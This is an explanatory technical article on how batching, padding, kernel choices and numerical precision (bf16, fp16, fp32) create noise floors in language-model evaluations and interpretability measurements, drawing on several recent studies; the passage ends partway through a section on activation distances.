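# Noise floors in language-model evaluation: how batching, padding and numerical precision change results

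## What is being measured, and what a noise floor is

A language model takes a text and computes a score for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Researchers evaluate such models by running them on fixed prompts and comparing numbers, such as how many questions two models answer correctly or how far a score moves when part of a model is switched off. The noise floor of a measurement is how much the result varies when the only changes are to settings that should not matter, such as how many prompts the computer processes at the same time.

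In this invented example, a researcher suspects that one attention head (a part of the model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones) helps the model continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". She removes the head's output, and the score of "Paris" falls by 0.05. She then puts the head back and runs the same prompt together with thirty-one others instead of alone, and the score falls by 0.125. The other prompts should have no bearing on the answer, yet adding them moved the score more than twice as far as removing the head did. Before she can treat the 0.05 drop as evidence about the head, she has to show that it wasn't a similar effect of how the computation was run.

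### From a prompt to a score

The program cuts the prompt into tokens and represents each as a list of numbers. The model's layers transform these lists one after another, and the intermediate numbers are its activations. At the last position the final layer computes one number $z_i$ for each token $i$ in the vocabulary. This number is the token's logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

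$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only the differences between logits affect token probabilities. If one token's logit rises by 0.125 and the others stay the same, its odds relative to any other token are multiplied by $e^{0.125}$, an increase of about 13 percent. A rise of 0.05 increases the odds by about 5 percent.

The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes the two usual ways of picking. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Greedy decoding, which most software offers as "temperature 0", always takes the token with the highest logit, so it involves no random draw.

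Under greedy decoding, a small change in the logits matters only if it changes which token has the highest logit. This is called a token flip. The top-two gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest logits, measures how close a step is to a flip. A logit shift of 0.125 cannot cause a flip when the gap is 3, but it can when the gap is 0.1. After a flip, the model is continuing a different text, so the outputs with and without the shift may differ from then on.

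Next, a scoring rule extracts an answer from the generated text and marks it. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked mathematical answers symbolically, extracted the chosen option on a multiple-choice knowledge test, and had several judges grade answers to open questions. Each question then yields a 1 or a 0, and the benchmark score is the mean. Scoring and averaging discard much of the information in the logits. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, a study of 180 text classifiers, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) found that settings which changed almost no predicted labels still moved the class probabilities by tens of percentage points.

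Studies of model internals usually stop earlier, at the logits. Their object is a component: an attention head, a neuron, or a feature, which is a direction in the activations that some method has learned to pick out. Researchers either remove the component's output (ablation) or replace it with the value it takes on another prompt (activation patching). *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) works with a typical definition of the resulting effect. For a correct token $c$ and an alternative $w$, the margin is $m = z_c - z_w$, and the effect of intervening on a set of neurons $S$ is

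$$\Delta(S) = m(\text{clean}) - m(S).$$

Four logits enter every $\Delta$, two from each run, and each of them carries its own rounding.

### Batches and padding

A GPU, the kind of processor that runs these models, can apply one operation to many prompts in little more time than it takes for one. Renting an H200, a data-centre GPU, costs around five dollars an hour according to Hugging Face's *Unlocking asynchronicity in continuous batching* (2026), so operators group prompts into batches to use as much of its capacity as they can. The batch size is the number of sequences in a batch, and the batch composition is which sequences it contains.

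GPU routines work best on rectangular blocks of numbers, but sequences in a batch rarely have the same length, so programs commonly pad the shorter ones with a meaningless token. A mask marks the padding so that the model ignores it. BentoML, a vendor of serving software, gives the example of four sequences with 1,024, 1,000, 50 and 20 tokens. When the shorter three are padded to 1,024, padding takes up 2,002 of the batch's 4,096 positions. Newer servers pack requests more tightly to avoid this waste, but their batches still change shape from moment to moment. According to *CoRun* (2026), which presents a scheduler for reproducible serving, the shape depends on when requests arrive, how long their prompts are and how much output each has generated so far.

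In principle, none of this affects the result for a given prompt, because the computation at each token position takes no data from the other sequences in the batch (*LLM-42*, 2026). But the batch does change how the processor groups its long additions, and since the processor rounds as it adds, a different grouping can give a slightly different number. A numerical perturbation is a change in an output that comes only from a different order of addition, block shape or number format.

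Some differences caused by padding are not rounding errors. Kasa and colleagues separate numerical changes from structural ones, in which the setting alters the input. In some of their classifiers, padding on the left pushed every real token to a higher position number. Because the models used those numbers, the padding changed their input.

### Number formats

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that sets its place within that scale. With $f$ stored fraction bits, neighbouring numbers between $2^k$ and $2^{k+1}$ are $2^{k-f}$ apart. This distance, called the grid step, doubles each time the magnitude doubles.

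| Format | Stored fraction bits | Grid step between 8 and 16 | Grid step between 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 23 | about 0.00000095 | about 0.0000019 |
| fp16 | 10 | 0.0078125 | 0.015625 |
| bf16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

Both fp16 and bf16 use 16 bits per number, half the memory of fp32. bf16 uses more of its bits for the exponent than fp16 does, so it covers a far wider range of magnitudes but leaves larger gaps between the values it can represent.

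In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model on the same sequences both alone and in batches of 32, and recorded the smallest non-zero change in the top-two gap. It was 0.0625 in bf16, 0.0078125 in fp16 and about 0.000001 in fp32, which are the grid steps in the table for numbers between 8 and 16.

In the invented case from the beginning, if the logit of "Paris" is near 20 and the program stores it in bf16, it can only change in multiples of 0.125, so it cannot fall by 0.05. A reported effect of 0.05 at that magnitude must be an average over many prompts or come from logits stored in a finer format. This coarse spacing also produces exact ties between tokens, which *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports as frequent in bf16 and does not count as flips.

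### A floor belongs to a quantity and a configuration

A model does not have a single noise floor. Eltahir, Eyad and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Factorized Context Attention*. Their method reads a long text in separate spans and scores each answer option by its log-odds against abstaining. To find a noise floor, they ran the spans eight at a time instead of one at a time on multiple-choice questions about novels, and changed nothing else.

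For values near the size of the answer logits, a bf16 score could change only in steps of 0.125. The option scores moved by a median of 0.25, by 0.63 at the 90th percentile and by at most 1.75. Out of 225 questions, six answers changed under one method of reading off the answer and five under the other. Because answers changed both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, the number of correct answers shifted by no more than three. Eltahir and colleagues therefore do not interpret differences of up to three questions, or about 1.3 percentage points, in their full set of 229.

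So a single change of setting has separate noise floors for option scores, individual answers and accuracy, and one can't be used in place of another. Knowing that accuracy is stable to within 1.3 points doesn't tell a team whether a 0.05 shift in a logit is more than noise. Knowing how much logits vary doesn't tell the team how stable its answers are either, because a logit can shift by several grid steps on every question without changing any answer.

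A reported noise floor must also include the configuration it was measured in. Kasa and colleagues call the full record of this configuration the serving context. It covers the software backend, device, number format, batch size, order of examples, each example's place in its batch, its neighbours, the padding policy and the rule for numbering positions. A floor measured in one serving context is evidence about that context. It may well be similar in another, but this is a guess until someone measures it there.

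A noise floor also differs from a floor effect, which occurs when a score is already as low as it can go. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), GPT-2 small, an early language model, answered 0 of 200 arithmetic problems correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy further. Removing individual attention heads did change the log-probability of the correct answer. The problem was the choice of accuracy as the measure, rather than rounding.

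### Exact repetition does not imply batch invariance

People use the word "deterministic" for two properties, which causes much confusion. The first is run-to-run repeatability. NVIDIA (2026) defines a computation as deterministic if multiple runs on the same input give bitwise identical results. By default, its library routine for adding up long lists guarantees this for the same input and launch configuration (how the GPU divides the work) on the same GPU. The second property, batch invariance, is stronger because it requires a sequence's output to be bitwise identical whatever batch it runs in. A batch-invariant system is also repeatable from run to run, but many repeatable systems are not batch-invariant.

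Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two bf16 matrices a thousand times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. Repeated runs of whole models also matched. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran every sequence alone twice, as an identity control, before running it in a batch. Over 32,640 steps in fp16, the second solitary run flipped no tokens, while the batch of 32 flipped 62. Eltahir and colleagues repeated their batched run on 11 questions and found a difference of exactly zero. In the tests for *BlockLock* (2026), a system for reproducible serving, solitary runs of the same request produced identical output tokens and identical top-twenty logits. Under standard batching, where the other requests in the batch changed, agreement varied by dataset.

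The perturbation is therefore the same each time for a fixed batch shape. It looks random to users of a public server because they don't control the batch, and fixing a random seed does not help. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), written by developers of a widely used serving program, describes a user who submits one prompt repeatedly and gets varying outputs because the server batches it with other people's requests. The Thinking Machines post, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, says results vary mainly because "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies".

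A researcher who runs an evaluation twice with identical settings and gets exactly the same score has shown that the system is repeatable, but not that its noise floor is zero. The noise floor refers to how much the score varies when settings such as batch size, padding and numerical precision change, and she didn't change any of them.

### Sampling, questions and wording

Evaluations also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with rounding. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, writes $A(x,\epsilon)$ for a model's mark on question $x$ with random seed $\epsilon$ and splits its variance in two:

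$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

The second term is prediction noise, which arises mainly because a model that samples its tokens gives different answers to the same question. Averaging over many answers reduces it. Greedy decoding removes the random sampling but not the numerical perturbation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that, with sampling, limited precision added variance beyond the intended randomness, and that bf16 tended to add more than higher-precision formats.

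The first term is data noise. A benchmark contains a finite set of questions, and another equally good set would give a different score. Wang's example is a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another 52. The standard deviation of such a count is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$, so a lead of two questions means little, even if both models answer every question deterministically. This uncertainty would remain on a batch-invariant system. Eltahir and colleagues report both data noise and numerical noise. Their method scored 1.3 points below an older one on the 229 questions, a gap no larger than their numerical floor. Resampling the questions gave a 95 percent interval of −4.4 to +1.7 points for the difference.

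The wording of the prompt also changes results. Faghih and colleagues compared answers to equivalent phrasings of the same question. Under greedy decoding, repeated runs of one phrasing differed in correctness in 0.2 to 4.9 percent of cases, which they attributed to the inference software. Different phrasings differed in correctness in up to 16.4 percent of cases.

Authors use the term "noise floor" for several of these sources, so the term alone doesn't identify which one was measured. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of bias scores, uses it for the change produced by rewording a test item, and scoring the same items again reproduced every number exactly. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) finds that four to six of every nine adjacent leaderboard positions fall within a noise floor, which it attributes mainly to the limited sample of prompts. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural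 values, follows a framework that separates question sampling, run-to-run randomness and choices of prompt or scoring, and states that its intervals cover only question sampling.

A single comparison can also mix these sources. *Which Differences Matter?* (2026) examined whether rewording a set of decision problems changes the advantage of fine-tuned models over their base model. Changing the batch size from 16 to 8, with the wording fixed, altered 1.95 percent of the base model's choices. When the original and reworded problems ran at different batch sizes, a purely verbal rewording seemed to raise the fine-tuned models' advantage by 0.19 percentage points. With the batch sizes matched, the same rewording lowered it by 0.09 points. Matching the batch sizes also shifted the result for a second rewording, in functional notation, by 0.28 points, but this did not change the direction of the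 effect, because that rewording still lowered the advantage by 2.64 points.

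## Why batch shape and number format change the result

Changing the batch can change a result because the GPU groups its rounded additions differently. This can happen even in a sum of four numbers.

### Addition that depends on order

In *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) write $x \oplus y$ for the sum of $x$ and $y$, rounded to the nearest representable number. If the exact sum lies halfway between two representable numbers, the usual rule picks the one whose last fraction bit is zero.

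Suppose a program adds 16 and three copies of 0.0625 in bf16, where the numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. The exact total is 16.1875. Three different orders give three different results:

$$((16 \oplus 0.0625) \oplus 0.0625) \oplus 0.0625 = 16$$

$$(16 \oplus 0.0625) \oplus (0.0625 \oplus 0.0625) = 16.125$$

$$16 \oplus ((0.0625 \oplus 0.0625) \oplus 0.0625) = 16.25$$

In the first line, each addition gives 16.0625, which lies halfway between 16 and 16.125 and rounds down to 16, so all the small numbers are lost. In the second, two of the small numbers are added together first, and their sum is large enough to change the total. In the third, all three are added first to give 0.1875, and the final sum rounds up. The grouping changes the result, so floating-point addition is not associative.

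Real kernels usually have smaller errors than this because they keep running totals in fp32 even when their inputs and outputs are in bf16. Totals added in different orders then differ by about one part in ten million, and in most cases both round to the same bf16 number. But if the totals lie close to the midpoint between two bf16 numbers, they can fall on opposite sides of it, and the stored values then differ by a full bf16 step. A model rounds thousands of numbers this way in every layer, and each layer starts from the rounded output of the previous one.

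### How the batch sets the order

A GPU contains many processors that work in parallel, and a kernel has to divide the work among them. *CoRun* illustrates this with a kernel that sums rows of four numbers, $a, b, c, d$, on two processors. If the batch contains one row, the kernel splits it to keep both processors busy, and the result is $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If the batch contains four rows, each processor gets whole rows and sums each row from left to right. With the four numbers from the example above, and bf16 throughout, the row would sum to 16.125 in a batch of one and to 16 in a batch of four.

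Language models compute long sums in normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Operations that treat each number separately, such as activation functions, have no order of addition to change.

Normalisation rescales the list of activations at each token position. A common version, RMSNorm, computes

$$y_i = \frac{g_i\,x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the list, the $g_i$ are learned weights and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The sum runs over the whole list. When the batch has many tokens, each processor can handle complete lists. When it has few, the kernel may split one list across several processors and then add the partial sums. A change in the last bit of the denominator can affect every entry of the list.

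In matrix multiplication, each output number is a sum of products $\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k b_k$, where $K$ is often in the thousands. The kernel cuts the output matrix into tiles and assigns them to processors. When a small batch generates one token per sequence, the output is only a few rows high and may not have enough tiles to keep every processor busy. Split-K therefore divides the $K$ products among several processors and adds up their partial sums. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that splitting made five of six matrix shapes 1.9 to 5.6 times faster. The sixth, the final multiplication that produces the logits, was already wide enough to fill the GPU. Splitting the sum into 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 parts gave five different outputs for each of the six shapes. If a library chooses the number of parts from the batch size, changing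 the batch size can therefore change the exact bits of the result.

In attention, the model compares the current token with each earlier one, obtains a score $s_j$ for each, and takes a weighted average of their value vectors $v_j$:

$$o = \sum_j \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}\, v_j$$

Both sums run over all the preceding text. Split-KV, the equivalent of Split-K here, cuts the text into ranges, processes them in parallel and combines the results. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), which studies kernels written by AI agents, gives a code example in which the batch size determines the number of splits and therefore which part of the text each partial sum covers. The developers of the large language model *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) ruled out Split-KV to achieve batch invariance.

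### Racing threads or changing batches

In the Thinking Machines Lab post of September 2025, Horace He argues that an older explanation, which he calls the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis, misses the main cause. According to that hypothesis, results vary because parallel hardware runs thousands of threads at once and they finish in an unpredictable order, which makes the order of the additions unpredictable too.

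The same input can give different results from run to run when threads use atomic adds, instructions that let many threads add to the same memory location in whatever order they arrive. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* tested a version of Split-K that merges its partial sums this way. In 15 of 18 combinations of matrix shape and GPU, fifty runs on the same input gave fifty different results. A version that merged the partial sums in a fixed order gave the same result every time.

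He's objection is that a language model's forward pass, the computation from prompt to logits, usually contains no atomic adds. *God Does Not Play Dice* also describes them as uncommon there. This fits with the thousand identical matrix multiplications in He's post, which used floating-point numbers and many parallel threads but gave the same result every time.

He then explains why users see varying answers if every kernel in the forward pass is deterministic. He argues that the server as a whole is also deterministic when its input includes every request in the batch. Answers vary because each user supplies only one of those requests.

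If racing threads caused the variation, rerunning exactly the same batch would often give a different result, whereas if the batch is the cause, results should change only when the batch does. In identity controls on language models, repeated runs have matched exactly, which supports He's account for ordinary inference.

His claim is about typical forward passes, and there are exceptions. In *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks*, Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin (2026) found that two runs of an image-restoration model with nondeterministic kernels differed by up to 0.01 decibels in image quality. The language model in the same study gave identical results across runs. *DeepSeek-V4* describes atomic adds as a frequent cause of variation in training. An identity control is therefore still worth the extra run, because it can reveal a nondeterministic kernel.

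### What the other sequences can change

A batch affects the result most directly through its total number of tokens, which sets the number of rows in most matrix multiplications. In a padded batch, this total is the number of sequences times the length of the longest one. In BentoML's example of four sequences padded to 1,024 tokens, replacing the longest with one of 2,048 tokens would double the rows from 4,096 to 8,192 without changing the batch size. The longest sequence also sets the width of the attention computation. The extra masked positions contribute zeros, which don't change a sum by themselves, but a wider block may change how the kernel groups the real positions.

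*DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a server can also switch between kernels as the batch changes, even if every kernel adds numbers in a fixed order. FlashAttention-3, an attention kernel, sets its number of splits and its tile width based on the batch. When a model runs on several GPUs, a step called all-reduce adds up their partial results, and the software chooses the all-reduce algorithm based on how many bytes the GPUs must send for that batch.

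It is hard to predict from the code whether two configurations of a kernel will give the same bits. Xin and colleagues found that two tile widths disagreed on 31 of 32 log-probabilities in one setting, while 18 configurations of a different kernel agreed exactly in a second setting. They conclude that only measurement can show whether two configurations agree.

Scheduling can also change the result. A server processes a prompt in one pass, called prefill, and then generates new tokens one at a time, called decode. In an example from the same paper, the server groups a request's earlier text differently when it prefills 100 tokens and decodes 50 than when it prefills all 150. The scheduler, and any stored results from earlier requests with the same opening, can change where prefill ends and decode begins.

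Changing the batch size doesn't always change the shape. Servers often prepare the sequence of kernels in advance for a few sizes and pad smaller batches up to the next prepared size. In *CoRun*'s example, a step with 31 tokens runs on the sequence prepared for 32. Someone who compared batches of 31 and 32 tokens on that server could find no difference and wrongly conclude that batch size has no effect.

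In mixture-of-experts models, the content of the other sequences in a batch can also affect the result. Some layers in these models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Changing the other sequences' content can therefore change how many tokens an expert processes, even when the number and length of the sequences stay the same.

Whether this changes any bits depends on the implementation. In the servers that Xin and colleagues studied, the expert kernel takes its settings from the total number of tokens in the batch, not from each expert's share. *CoRun* kept the decode batch at a fixed size and got identical outputs from mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 regardless of the other requests. This suggests that the experts' shares alone did not alter the results there. However, if a design limits how many tokens an expert accepts,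 another sequence could displace a token from its expert and change the computation itself.

### When the neighbours' content makes no difference

*CoRun* separates batch invariance from a weaker property, position invariance. A kernel is position-invariant if moving a sequence to another place in the batch leaves its output unchanged, as long as the overall shape stays fixed. If $X$ is the batch, $P$ any reordering of it and $F_n$ the kernel for a batch of $n$ sequences, this means

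$$F_n(PX) = P\,F_n(X).$$

The table gives the properties of the kernels in *CoRun*'s own system. The two kinds of all-reduce differ in whether they add the GPUs' results in a fixed order.

| Operation | Unaffected by batch size | Unaffected by position at a fixed shape |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, softmax, matrix multiplication | No | Yes |
| Attention with Split-KV | No | No |
| Attention without Split-KV | Yes | Yes |
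| Ring all-reduce | No | No |
| Fixed-tree all-reduce | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a researcher keeps her prompt in the same place in a batch and replaces the other prompts with different ones of the same lengths. If the server also uses the same kernels and schedule, every operation in the table adds the numbers for her prompt in the same order, and none of those numbers come from the other prompts. Her result should be identical to the last bit. If her prompt also moves to another place in the batch, her result should stay identical only if the system avoids Split-KV and ring all-reduce.

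A difference in the first case therefore can't come from the batch shape. It could come from atomic adds, expert routing, or a faulty mask that lets one sequence affect another.

### The size of a grid step

For numbers from $2^e$ up to $2^{e+1}$, the grid step is $2^{e-7}$ in bf16, $2^{e-10}$ in fp16 and $2^{e-23}$ in fp32. The bf16 step should therefore be $2^3 = 8$ times the fp16 step at any magnitude, and the fp16 step should be $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ times the fp32 step. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured exactly these ratios between the smallest changes that batching caused in each format.

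Because the step between adjacent bf16 values grows with their size, a fixed threshold covers fewer steps at larger magnitudes. An effect of 0.1 is larger than one step when the logits are between 8 and 16, but smaller than one step when they are between 16 and 32. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *The Path Not Taken* when they counted how many of a model's weights had changed during training. A fixed tolerance could count too many or too few, so they used one proportional to the size of the weight.

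Changing the number format can greatly increase a model's loss. Salishev and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia-70M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and got 4.55 nats in fp32 and 6.68 in bf16. Loss here is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, so the probability of the correct token fell on average by a factor of about eight.

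The cause is mainly the size of the logits. Their median is 1,061, while the top two differ by a median of only 0.73. The large offset they share would cancel in the softmax, but the computer rounds each logit with the offset included. Salishev and colleagues give the bf16 step as 8 "near 1000". This is correct for the median logit, which lies between $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ and $2^{11} = 2{,}048$, where the step is $2^{10-7} = 8$. Just below 1,024, including at exactly 1,000, the step is 4. Both steps are several times the typical top-two gap, so rounding gives many of the leading tokens the same value and erases their ranking.

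When Salishev and colleagues stored only the weights in bf16 and did the arithmetic in fp32, the loss was 4.56, so rounding the weights did not cause the problem. They attribute 1.7 of the 2.1 nats to the final multiplication that produces the logits and the rest to attention. The bf16 result repeated exactly from run to run, so an identity control would not have detected the problem.

Logits this large are unusual, and a loss of two nats is weak evidence about bf16 in other models. The case does show that a researcher needs to know both the number format and the typical size of the logits to judge how coarse her measurements are.

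### When a shift changes the chosen token

With a bound on the perturbation, a researcher can work out which top-two gaps are safe from a token flip. Let $z_1$ be the highest logit and $z_2$ the second highest, with the gap $g = z_1 - z_2$. Suppose a change of batch moves each logit by at most $Q$. In the worst case the leader falls by $Q$ and the runner-up rises by $Q$, so the new gap satisfies

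$$g' \ge (z_1 - Q) - (z_2 + Q) = g - 2Q.$$

If $g > 2Q$, the new gap is still positive, so the second-ranked token cannot overtake the first. No lower-ranked token can either, because it starts at least as far behind.

A gap below $2Q$ makes a flip possible but doesn't guarantee one, because both logits may move in the same direction by the same amount, leaving the gap unchanged. In bf16, with logits between 16 and 32, gaps are multiples of 0.125. If no logit moves by more than one step, then $Q = 0.125$ and any gap of 0.375 or more is too large to flip. A gap of 0.25 can shrink to an exact tie, in which case the software's tie-breaking rule determines the token. Gaps of 0.125 or zero can reverse.

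The required gap depends on what $Q$ measures. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also require a gap above $2Q$, but they estimate $Q$ from changes in the gap itself, which already include the movement of both logits. For the top two tokens, a gap above $Q$ would therefore be enough, and their factor of two adds a safety margin. However, their $Q$ is the 99.9th percentile of the observed changes, not the maximum, so one step in a thousand exceeds it, and a long answer can contain more than a thousand steps.

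### A small set of fixed paths

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe the perturbation as "a small set of arithmetic paths" rather than as noise, because it repeats exactly for a given prompt, batch shape and set of kernels. When they compared running a prompt alone with running it in batches of 16, 32 and 64, all three batch sizes gave exactly the same standard deviation, maximum, share of unchanged steps and number of flips. They infer that the library added numbers in the same order for all three.

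Two shapes sometimes share the same computational path. With sequences of 384 tokens, a batch of 16 changed the top-two gap at 54 percent of steps, while a batch of 32 changed it at none. With 512 tokens, none of the tested batch sizes made any difference. A researcher who tested only at 512 tokens would have wrongly concluded that her system was batch-invariant. On Apple's Metal software, the outputs were bit-identical at the shapes tested, so this variation depends on how a library implements the operation and isn't inevitable with floating-point numbers.

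Repeating an evaluation twenty times with the same batches gives one observation copied twenty times, so a standard error computed from the repeats would be zero. Batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 in the experiment above also amount to a single observation. To learn how much a result varies, a team has to change settings that lead to different paths, and it should count distinct paths rather than runs.

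The perturbation differs from prompt to prompt, so a team can describe its distribution over many prompts with percentiles. Averaging over prompts may cancel some of it, but the positive and negative changes won't necessarily balance. If one computation path shifts a score slightly upwards on a particular set of prompts, it will do so in every repetition.

Users of a public server can still reasonably treat the path as random, but the randomness comes from the server's traffic. If a team tests one model at a quiet hour and another at a busy one, the two may run at systematically different batch sizes, and repeating the comparison at the same hours would reproduce any bias.

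Testing every path is also rarely possible. Xin and colleagues counted 18,472 configurations of FlashAttention-3 and estimated that measuring each one once would take almost five days on a four-GPU machine. A single deployment uses far fewer, but the largest perturbation found in a handful of tests is still only a lower bound on the largest the system can produce.

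## Experiments that vary only batch size or number format

A change in output can be attributed to the batch or the number format only if the text, software and GPU stay the same. Two studies did this in detail. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared the logits for the same texts run alone and in batches. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, compared a model's activations across batch sizes and formats, then tested whether classifiers that use those activations still produced the same outputs.

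### Logits for the same text, alone and in a batch

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty took sequences of equal length from Wikipedia text, ran each one alone, and recorded the five highest logits and their tokens at every position. They repeated these individual runs as an identity control, then ran the same sequences in a batch and looked up the logits of the recorded tokens. Batching can change the order of the top tokens, so comparing the highest logit in each run could have meant comparing two different tokens.

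The table compares inputs run alone with inputs run in batches of 32, using Qwen2.5-0.5B on an NVIDIA L4 GPU. The model read a fixed text rather than its own output, so a flip at one position could not affect the next. The middle columns show the change in the gap between the top two logits, which depends on how both logits moved.

| Format | Standard deviation of the change | 99.9th percentile | Flips in 32,640 steps |
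|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 0.084 | 0.375 | 320 |
| fp16 | 0.0105 | 0.047 | 45 |
| fp32 | 0.000012 | 0.000055 | 0 |

The changes in bf16 and fp16 look the same when measured in grid steps. In both formats, the standard deviation is about 1.3 steps, the 99.9th percentile is exactly six steps, and about half of the changes are zero because the underlying difference is too small to remain after rounding.

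In fp32 the standard deviation is about 12 steps and only about 5 percent of the changes are zero. (The paper's table lists 94.8 percent zeros for fp32, but its text gives 5 percent, so the table probably shows the non-zero share.) Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty explain that the fp32 grid is fine enough to show the error accumulated through the whole computation, while coarser formats round most of it away. The share of zeros also depends on the model. It was 3.6 percent for GPT-Neo-125M and 64.5 percent for DistilGPT-2.

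They conclude that a margin measured in one format can be converted to another by counting fraction bits. Their figures support this for bf16 and fp16, but not for fp32, where dividing the fp16 standard deviation by 8,192 gives about one-ninth of the value they measured.

In an earlier fp16 run, apparently on an older T4 GPU, all 62 flips occurred at steps where the gap was below 0.05. These made up 1,405 of the 32,640 steps (4.3 percent), and 4.4 percent of them flipped. The largest change in the gap was 0.086, so no step with a wider gap could have flipped. On the L4 the standard deviation was almost the same, but the largest change was 0.133, so a safety threshold based on the T4's maximum would be too low for the L4.

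Larger perturbations cause more flips, roughly in proportion. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* measured the gap between the top two tokens at 2.6 million generated tokens and found that gaps below 0.1 are spread almost evenly. Halving the perturbation therefore roughly halves the number of steps at risk of a flip, and no perturbation is small enough to rule flips out. The counts in the table are consistent with this, since bf16 has about eight times the perturbation of fp16 and about seven times as many flips.

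By the same rule, the fp32 run should have had about 0.05 flips, since its perturbation is about 870 times smaller than in fp16. The run was therefore likely to show zero flips even if fp32 does flip occasionally. At that rate, a flip would occur about once every 630,000 steps.

### Predictors that failed

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tested whether anything other than the number format predicts the size of the perturbation. They tried eight candidates one at a time, comparing the standard deviation at steps where the candidate was high with that at steps where it was low.

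Raising the batch size from 2 to 64 changed the standard deviation by 3 percent, and position in the sequence changed it by about 5 percent. Steps with a larger top logit had somewhat larger perturbations (a ratio of 1.23), while steps with larger activations had smaller ones (0.72). How widely attention spreads over earlier tokens had no significant correlation with perturbation size over 24,480 steps (0.94), although it was the candidate with the best physical motivation, because diffuse attention adds up more terms.

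The logits moved slightly less at uncertain steps, where the model spreads its probability over many tokens, than at confident ones. The top token still flips more often at uncertain steps because the gap between the top two logits is narrower.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty conclude that the standard deviation is constant for a given model, format and GPU. This is a reasonable approximation, since no candidate changed it by more than a factor of 1.4. But they didn't test combinations, and the constant doesn't carry over even to a closely related model. The 99.9th percentile in bf16 was 0.375 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.75 for its instruction-tuned version. One possible reason is that the instruction-tuned model's logits lie between 16 and 32, where the spacing between bf16 values is twice as large, so six steps come to 0.75 instead of 0.375.

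### Batch invariance by accident

Batch size had little effect on how large the perturbation was, but at some shapes it determined whether any occurred. The table gives the share of steps at which the top-two gap changed for the instruction-tuned model in bf16 on the L4.

| Batch size | Sequences of 256 tokens | 288 tokens | 320 tokens | 384 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53.8% | 56.2% | 54.1% | 53.5% | 0% |
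| 16 | 54.8% | 55.9% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 32 | 54.8% | 55.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The total number of tokens does not explain the pattern. Eight sequences of 512 tokens (4,096 in total) showed no change, while 32 sequences of 288 tokens (9,216 in total) changed at more than half of the steps. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty warn that the zeros are a hazard for measurement and advise against using them as a remedy, because they depend on one library, one GPU and one model.

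The study's early bf16 runs on the T4 showed no batch effect because the T4 lacks native bf16 support and the software had switched to code that happened to be batch-invariant.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, studied how an auditor could check a claimed computation by repeating it, and also found that different batch sizes sometimes gave identical results. During prefill, the differences between batch sizes disappeared as the text grew longer, first at the larger batch sizes, and above about 4,000 tokens every batch size gave the same result. Cankaya attributes this to the library's choice of kernel, which depends on the number of rows in the multiplication when texts are short but stops changing once there are enough rows.

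During decode each sequence contributes only one row, so batch size still matters. Some adjacent batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, gave identical outputs, but this became rarer as the text grew. Replacing the other sequences in the batch never had any effect. A team that measures its noise floor only on long prompts could therefore find no variation, then see it as soon as the model starts to generate. There is no general safe length either, since invariance began at 512 tokens in one study and around 4,000 in the other.

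### Activations in three models

Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B on film reviews, text messages and questions, using batches of 4, 8 and 16 in all three number formats. Khatri padded every input to 128 tokens so that its padded length did not depend on the batch. Each model then generated 20 tokens by greedy decoding. Khatri recorded activations at four depths in the model for the last prompt token and for generated tokens 5, 10 and 20.

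If $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the activations for the same text in two runs, the relative distance between them is

$$d(a,b) = \frac{\lVert x_a - x_b \rVert_2}{\lVert x_a \rVert_2}.$$

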